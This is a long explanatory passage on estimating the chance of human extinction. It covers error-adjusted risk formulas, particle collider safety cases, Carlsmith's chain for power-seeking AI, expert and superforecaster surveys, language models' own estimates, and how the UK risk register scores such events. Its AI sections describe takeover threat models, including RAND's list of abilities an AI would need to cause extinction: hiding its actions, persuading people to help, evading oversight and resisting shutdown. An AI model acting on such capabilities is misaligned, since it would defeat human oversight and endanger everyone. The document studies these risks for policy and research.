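The methods that score best on the other criteria are the hardest to use. Adapting an existing climate or epidemic model scores highest, but only people who know the model thoroughly can do it safely. Scientists designed most of these models for ordinary conditions, so a catastrophic result may reflect a real danger or a failure of the model.

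The ratings are themselves informal judgements, and a method's average performance matters less than how well someone uses it. Beard and colleagues found that existential risk researchers often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist. They also found that researchers rarely state how unsure they are, partly because admitting doubt can make an estimate look less credible.

About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an abstract argument. Even the fault tree for AI that the review mentions relied on opinions for its numbers.

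The two reviews differ on whether to combine methods. Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining them and showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking for a final judgement. Beard and colleagues worry that a single combined answer would hide what each method had shown. They would prefer researchers to choose the method that suits their purpose and use it well.

Seth Baum, the risk analyst who questioned the survival record, replied to Beard and colleagues in a 2020 paper, which he summarises in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that most of the estimates they collected give the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war or an eruption, not the chance that it would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, researchers would need to study what happens to the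 survivors. In the invented chain above, the first three steps give only the chance of the event, a 6% chance of a worldwide outbreak, and the fourth step is needed to reach the 0.06% chance of extinction.

Baum also argues that people often don't need a probability estimate. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 0.001%. Many officials make decisions without such estimates, and may learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the number. This is good advice for precautions with few drawbacks, but it doesn't help when safety requires a serious sacrifice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers had no large statistical trials to show whether it was safe to launch, but somebody still had to decide. The paper argues that decisions about AI must likewise rely on rough and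 disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every method described so far can produce a very small estimate of risk, and the chance that someone made a mistake in calculating it may be much larger than the estimate itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to take this into account.

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

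P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. A safety study estimates only P(*X*|*A*), the risk if its own reasoning is sound. The rest of the formula covers the possibility that it isn't.

Suppose a study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, and we think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, we still think the catastrophe very unlikely, again one in a thousand. The total is

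(10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

or about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the study would be a far better explanation than extraordinarily bad luck.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often serious flaws occur. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical research which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. A flaw can be an error in calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can also leave something out, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium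 that supplied most of the explosion's energy. Or the underlying theory can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm.

The correction matters much less for larger risks. If a study finds a 10% chance of disaster, allowing for the possibility of error in this example would leave the estimate at about 10%. The correction could also lower a very high estimate. A tiny estimate has far more room for error above it than below, so doubt about the argument almost always raises the estimate.

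Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their argument was wrong and that people should accept the study's estimate of one in a billion, the overall probability would still rise to about one in 10 million.

But the formula doesn't supply P(*X*|not *A*), and that value can determine the result. If the chance of catastrophe were only one in a million even when the study was flawed, the total in the example would be about two in a billion, twice the original figure. Many mistakes barely change a conclusion, so even a high rate of error need not imply much extra danger. The correction is most persuasive when the study is the only reason to think the danger is small.

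### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have had to estimate such threats for two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

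The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many have far more energy than any collider can produce, yet the Moon and the stars have survived. Arnon Dar and colleagues used this argument in 1999 to put the risk from strange matter at Brookhaven below 2 in a billion per year.

The safety case for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the risk the study had calculated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found that the safety case had ignored the observation selection effect. Their corrected calculation lowered the upper limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument had not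 meant that the collider was dangerous.

The physicist Adrian Kent had criticised the safety studies on other grounds in 2004. He found mistakes in the probabilities that different versions of the studies reported, but he mainly argued that the limits were too weak to be reassuring even if they were right. A risk of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 2 in 100 million over ten years of operation, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that expected death toll. Kent compared the limits with official policy on radiation and concluded that the risk should be no higher than about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year, even without counting future generations.

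His criticism shows that "less than 2 in a billion" was not enough by itself, but it doesn't show that anyone should have expected 120 deaths. An upper limit means only that a particular argument rules out any higher risk. The Brookhaven physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far smaller.

A 2008 study used three arguments to assess whether black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider could be dangerous. First, several theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, black holes created by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the fact that both still exist would be evidence of safety. If those black holes did not keep a charge, dangerous ones would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it fails, so the conclusion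 is less likely to be wrong than if it relied on only one.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still thought the collider needed further review. They supposed that the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths, which is equivalent to a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the chance of a fatal flaw in the safety case was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without an argument.

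Yet 0.15% may be too high. Even if all the safety arguments failed, a disaster would still require physics that nobody had ever observed. The collider has since run for years without harm, which is some evidence that the risk was small, but people had to decide whether to run it before that evidence existed.

Some physicists put the risk extremely low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 study, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. If there was a one in a million chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the risk was one in a trillion, which is 10<sup>28</sup> times larger than 10<sup>−40</sup>. That may still be low enough to accept, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure of 10<sup>−40</sup>.

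### A chain for AI

The best-known chain of estimates for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published it in 2021 and 2022 while working for Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely power-seeking AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each estimate in the chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Carlsmith's step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
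| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

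These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems, so an estimate made today would probably give the first two steps higher probabilities. But raising both to 100% would only increase the product from 5% to 10%. Most of the disagreement about AI concerns the later steps, where there is much less evidence.

The chain also ends with people losing power, not with their deaths. To estimate the chance of human extinction, someone would need to multiply the result by the chance that AI systems in control would kill everyone. If that chance were one in five, Carlsmith's 5% would become 1%.

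Critics of estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps object that people hesitate to put any step close to 100%, so adding steps lowers the result even when the danger is the same. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. But this method forces analysts to say what must go wrong, and a critic can then dispute one step without rejecting the rest.

The formula for model error gives little help here. A safety study by physicists might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, but nobody could claim such a low chance for six opinions about a technology that didn't yet exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's chain is badly wrong. If the true risk in that case is zero, the total falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the true risk in that case is 50%, the total rises to 27.5%.

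### The RAND study

In 2025, the RAND team discussed earlier chose not to estimate the probability of extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they doubted the value of such probabilities for policy. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only complete extinction, since a few thousand survivors might eventually restore the population.

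The team studied how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, although the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It also could not rule out extinction through a deliberate effort to heat the planet far beyond ordinary climate change. The researchers thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

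They found that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This is useful because people can look for these abilities in real systems without agreeing on a probability. The first requirement is disputable, however, since the machine Yudkowsky imagined would kill people only to use their atoms for something else. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly describes a system that makes large-scale changes to the Earth's environment for some other purpose, regardless of whether people survive.

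In the comments on the forum post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, its author argues that an AI with lasting control over humanity would not need to hurry or hide, and could kill any survivors over centuries. This weakens the argument that isolated communities would survive, but it assumes that AI has already taken control, which may be the hardest step.

### Other routes from AI to extinction

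RAND's scenarios involve an AI that acts against people. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists two other proposed routes to catastrophe: people use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI accelerates dangerous research beyond governments' ability to control it. Both involve older hazards. If AI helps someone build a virus, for instance, it raises the first probability in the invented chain and perhaps some of the others.

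Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add a slower route that requires no AI system to misbehave. As companies and governments hand over more work and decisions to AI, people might lose their jobs, their influence and eventually the skills to manage without it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation, and might stop doing so if AI could supply both.

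Gradual disempowerment would not require an AI to meet RAND's first requirement or to deceive anyone. But people could live for a very long time without power, so extinction would require a further step, such as machines taking over the land and energy that people need to grow food. That step is the least developed part of the argument. Gradual disempowerment is also hard to estimate with the usual methods because it has no single moment of failure to put at the top of a fault tree.

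In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, addressed the more sudden kind of loss of control. According to Axios, AI systems could cause this only if they became much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they were doing, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities match RAND's requirements.

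The report's reassuring judgement applied to the systems of early 2026. The cases of malicious AI agents that Axios described in September make the February assessment a poor guide to what later systems can do, though they don't show that any system has all the abilities on the list.

Such incidents could eventually serve as near misses, like asteroids that pass close to the Earth. One researcher in Beard and colleagues' review had already extrapolated from past AI failures, though without giving a probability. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching for trouble with three indicators borrowed from models of animal populations and ecosystems. Analysts would still have to estimate how often a smaller failure leads to extinction before they could turn either approach into a probability, and no incident so far provides that number.

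## What do experts and forecasters say, and should policy rely on it?

No record or model gives a probability of extinction from AI, so most published figures come from asking people. In an informal survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates also lists the participants' medians for particular hazards. The table compares some of these with the estimates Toby Ord published in *The Precipice*.

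| Cause | Conference participants (2008): extinction by 2100 | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 10% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% | Part of a 2% estimate for "other" man-made risks |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| **All causes** | **19%** | **17%** |

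The totals are close, but Ord and the participants disagree widely about individual risks. Ord's estimates cover more than extinction, so if he shared the participants' beliefs, his figures would be at least as high as theirs. But his figure for nuclear war is a tenth of theirs.

Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective. He writes that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, explains that a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in six of the days to which she gives a one-in-six chance, but that nobody can check Ord's numbers this way. His numbers also rank the hazards, with AI far above climate change and climate change far above asteroids, and this ranking could be right even if every number is wrong. The data scientist would rank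 AI much lower. A government also can't work out how much to spend from a ranking alone.

James Fodor responded to Ord with an estimate of 0.05% for AI, 200 times lower than Ord's. However, he considered only one route to catastrophe and said nobody should take his figure very seriously. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said of his own 10% estimate, "it's kind of a random number".

Aird converted eight estimates of total risk to a common period. They average 18% per century and range from about 1% to 51%. The eight include Ord's estimate and the conference's, so the average is not independent support for either. The others include Rees's odds on the survival of civilisation and a version of the doomsday argument. Aird warns that many of the estimators had read each other's figures or talked to each other, which makes any cluster of similar numbers weaker evidence than it appears.

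### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, an American research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at leading venues responded, and different respondents saw different versions of the question about catastrophe. The most general version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

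Another version of the question added a limit of 100 years, and the mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%, as Grey and Segerie report. A further version asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Taken as the beliefs of a single group, these answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all of them together. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

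Around 20,000 researchers received invitations, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If people with that fear were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that critics have underrated the survey's methods, partly because the group described them too briefly in 2022. Even with a perfect sample, knowing how to train a neural network wouldn't make the respondents experts on how a species dies out.

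The 2016 survey also produced a median of 5%, although it asked about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as an example. Researchers' opinions may have been stable, or people may say 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to sound too sure. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines asking a friend who knows little about volcanoes for the chance of an enormous eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% certain, and so says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

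The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Before a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the general question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. These respondents had chosen to attend, and AI had also progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the two surveys.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a more ambitious project, which tried to improve estimates by having people debate them. The institute brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose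 research gave rise to the term, was one of the organisers.

Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-run questions against outcomes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. If everyone seriously tries to find the truth, each person's best guide to the others' answers should be their own best estimate of the truth.

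The specialists' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. A separate survey of 912 college graduates gave 5% for all causes and 2% for AI, but the estimate for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million when the question was asked differently.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates. If both groups had moved by the same factor until they met, each would have put extinction from AI at about 1%. We would normally expect people to give some ground to opponents they regard as equally well informed. The lack of movement suggests that neither group thought the other's judgement on this subject was as good as its own.

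The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

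In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. Most of the disagreement was about forecasts and causes, and little was about values or present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

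Evidence can in principle settle disagreements of this kind, but people would have to lose control of a superhuman system to get the clearest evidence on whether they could recover.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%. On this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

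Although the participants underestimated change in some areas, they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people's accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their views on long-run risk, so a government can't choose between 3% and 0.38% by finding out which participants forecast better.

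Later forecasts of AI progress were also too slow. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them against what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd is a member of LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, and he was more optimistic than most. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

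Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most people correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

AI forecasters have the same blind spot. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In the summer 2026 contest that Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters still beat the ten best bots, but the margin was not statistically significant. Yet that same summer, according to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026.

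Whether people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk of extinction depends on how they reached their estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 4% chance of killing everyone if it does. She puts extinction from AI at 0.4%, about the same as the superforecasters' median. If the progress of the past two years persuades her that superintelligence is 90% likely by then, her estimate rises to 3.6%, slightly above the specialists' median, even though she thinks superintelligence is no more dangerous than before.

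Another forecaster may have started at 0.4% because he thought superintelligence would almost certainly arrive but was very unlikely to kill everyone. Recent progress gives him little reason to change his estimate. He might raise it if he thinks safety research now has less time to succeed, or lower it if he expects capable AI to help with that research. He can't tell from high scores in mathematics which effect is larger.

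The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask panel members what would happen under specific scenarios for AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that includes many such questions, about harms ranging in scale from financial losses caused by cybercrime to major AI disasters. Comparing the scenarios reveals part of the extra risk that panel members attribute to fast progress. If progress turns out faster than they expected, their forecasts for the fast scenario still apply.

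### Ten per cent from 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the general version of the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. Asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers.

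The models' agreement on 10% is less impressive than the same agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably include the published surveys and much commentary on them. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train models to respond.

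More expensive models gave higher estimates, which is harder to dismiss as repetition of published figures. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% for models that cost $16. More capable models usually cost more, so perhaps better understanding leads to greater concern. However, newer models are also usually more capable, and they did not give higher estimates than older ones. More time spent reasoning did not change the best guess much either, though it made the models allow for higher risks. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

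AI systems' skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't give much reason to trust the 10% estimate. The systems that match top forecasters usually have special software built around them, whereas Kauk's models didn't even have web access. Ordinary questions also have answers that developers can check. The estimate may still influence opinion, because anyone who asks several chatbots will probably get an answer near 10% from each and could mistake this for a consensus that human experts don't share.

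### The case against using the numbers

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should set aside all estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if companies use forecasts privately. They object to a state limiting people's freedom because of a forecast, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models. They think the state owes an explanation to the people it restricts, so the forecaster has to be able to explain the number.

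A forecaster could base an estimate on a reference class, a set of similar past events such as the accidents in an insurer's records. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

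A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases. Physicists can use nuclear test data to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor say the written reasons they gave were the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

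Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is little evidence that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Even so, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

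This is a good reason not to infer skill at rare events from success at predicting elections. It doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration, because only one question in a hundred in their example has a true probability below 1%. Suppose a test consisted entirely of unrelated events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true chance were 1%, as the second forecaster says, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 such events happened, so a few hundred questions could cast serious doubt on her forecasts. But a person who passed this test with questions about floods and bank failures might still know nothing about extinction, so the missing reference class is the greater problem.

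Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they believe it will change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, but only a tiny penalty for overestimating rare events. Under this rule, a forecaster unsure whether to say 0.01% or 1% does better to say 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that other biases push estimates down, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. titotal names one such bias, people's tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present.

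Some of their advice from 2024 looks weaker now. They thought that anyone who used the tournament's figures at all should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', but the 2025 check found the two groups equally accurate overall and the superforecasters worse on AI. They also saw more promise in forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, but Todd found that these forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. If skilled forecasters misjudge where AI will be in 18 months, their extinction estimates for 2100 deserve less confidence, whether high or low.

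### Deciding without an agreed number

Supporters of using probabilities reply that every decision implies one anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a thousandth of the chance that AI kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive and a value of $5 million per life, it is worth the money if that chance is above

$2 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.001 × $5 million) = 0.005%

or 1 in 20,000. An official who accepts these assumptions but rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. If the official refuses to estimate the chance and leaves the benefit out of the calculation, the effect is the same as putting the chance at zero.

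Officials in this example don't need a precise estimate. They only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The superforecasters' median is 76 times that level and the specialists' is 600 times, so the disagreement between the two groups doesn't affect the decision. Someone who regards both medians as guesswork could still reject the precaution, but would have to explain why the chance is below 1 in 20,000.

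Regulators often ask whether a danger exceeds the level that society tolerates. MIT Sloan reports that 272 international experts in one study judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the usual thresholds. That judgement is still expert opinion, and it covers disasters much smaller than extinction.

More drastic policies do depend on whether the specialists or the superforecasters are right. Suppose a permanent halt to advanced AI would halve the chance of extinction from AI and cost the world $200 trillion, a little less than two years of economic output. With the same value per life, the halt would be worth its cost only if the chance of extinction without it is above 1%. It would therefore be justified under the specialists' median of 3% but not under the superforecasters' 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies most strongly here, because such a large sacrifice would depend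 on the difference between two sets of guesses.

A person who can't choose between such numbers can use imprecise probabilities, which represent uncertainty by a range. She might put the chance between 0.1% and 10% and compare her options at every point in that range. The $2 billion precaution is worth its price throughout, so she should support it. The halt is worth its cost in only part of the range, so she needs another rule to decide. If she judges each option by its worst outcome within the range, she will choose the halt, because at 10% it prevents far more harm than it costs. If she accepts a change only when it is worthwhile across the whole range, she will let development continue. Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the burden of proof, which is a political question.

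A range still needs some basis for its upper and lower ends. titotal illustrates the usual argument for rough numbers with the population of Tanzania. People who have never looked it up still know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so a guess carries some information. They can narrow it down further because they know roughly how many people live in other countries, but nothing comparable limits a guess about extinction. If the lower end of the range in the earlier example were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, even the $2 billion precaution would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

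Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid much of this by choosing policies that make sense across many estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Requiring AI companies to report serious accidents might be such a policy. A reader commenting on their essay asks whether policies should also work if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because accident reports could be worth having at any level of risk and still be far from adequate if the risk is 10%. The reader adds that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

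Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction already include a guess about what people will do. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody intervenes, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. A forecaster may put extinction at 1% because she expects governments to pass strict laws. If a government cites her 1% as a reason not to pass them, the assumption behind her estimate no longer holds.

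Officials need forecasts of the difference a particular policy would make. Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will eventually supply these cheaply, since they can work through thousands of combinations of circumstances that would exhaust a human panel. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success would show that AI can predict the effects of decisions in a game, but forecasts about extinction still could not be checked this way.

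## How do governments and laws handle the risk of extinction?

Officials have to plan for disasters even when forecasters disagree. Most of their plans are for emergencies with survivors to rescue, and they rarely cover human extinction.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, it covers 95 risks, including floods, cyberattacks and pandemics. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance of that scenario occurring within five years, or within two for malicious acts such as terrorism.

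An estimated chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2 to 1% scores 2, 1 to 5% scores 3, 5 to 25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. The table applies these bands to some events with little or no record. The estimates for 2100 come from the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the calculation spreads each one evenly over the years.

| Event | Estimate | Chance in five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (the register's own entry) | | 5–25% | 4 |
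| Extinction from all causes (specialists) | 6% by 2100 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Extinction from AI (specialists) | 3% by 2100 | 0.19% | 1 |
| Extinction from AI (superforecasters) | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Existential catastrophe from natural causes (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 per century | 0.0005% | 1 |

Even using the specialists' estimate, extinction from AI gets the lowest score, the same as extinction from natural causes, which is nearly 400 times less likely. A forecaster who expected most of the danger from AI to come within five years would score it higher.

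The impact scale also stops far short of extinction. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the top band for deaths begins just above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people in the UK would get the same score for deaths as one that killed all 69 million. Scores mainly reflect harm inside the country, and the register gave "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" an impact score of 4 out of 5.

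The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released internal rules, apparently from an earlier edition, that generally require evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year before officials score a risk. Ord's estimate for natural causes, about one in a million per year, is below that threshold, but the superforecasters' estimate for AI, about 1 in 20,000 per year, is above it. The rules also exclude risks with too little evidence to assess, so officials could leave out an unprecedented event however likely it was.

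This is mostly sensible for emergency planners, because hospitals and fire services cannot respond after human extinction. But someone else has to be responsible for preventing it, and a low score in the register is not evidence that this work is unimportant.

The register classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that officials assess separately. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already included them. He did not say how likely the department thought these scenarios were.

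### The American exception

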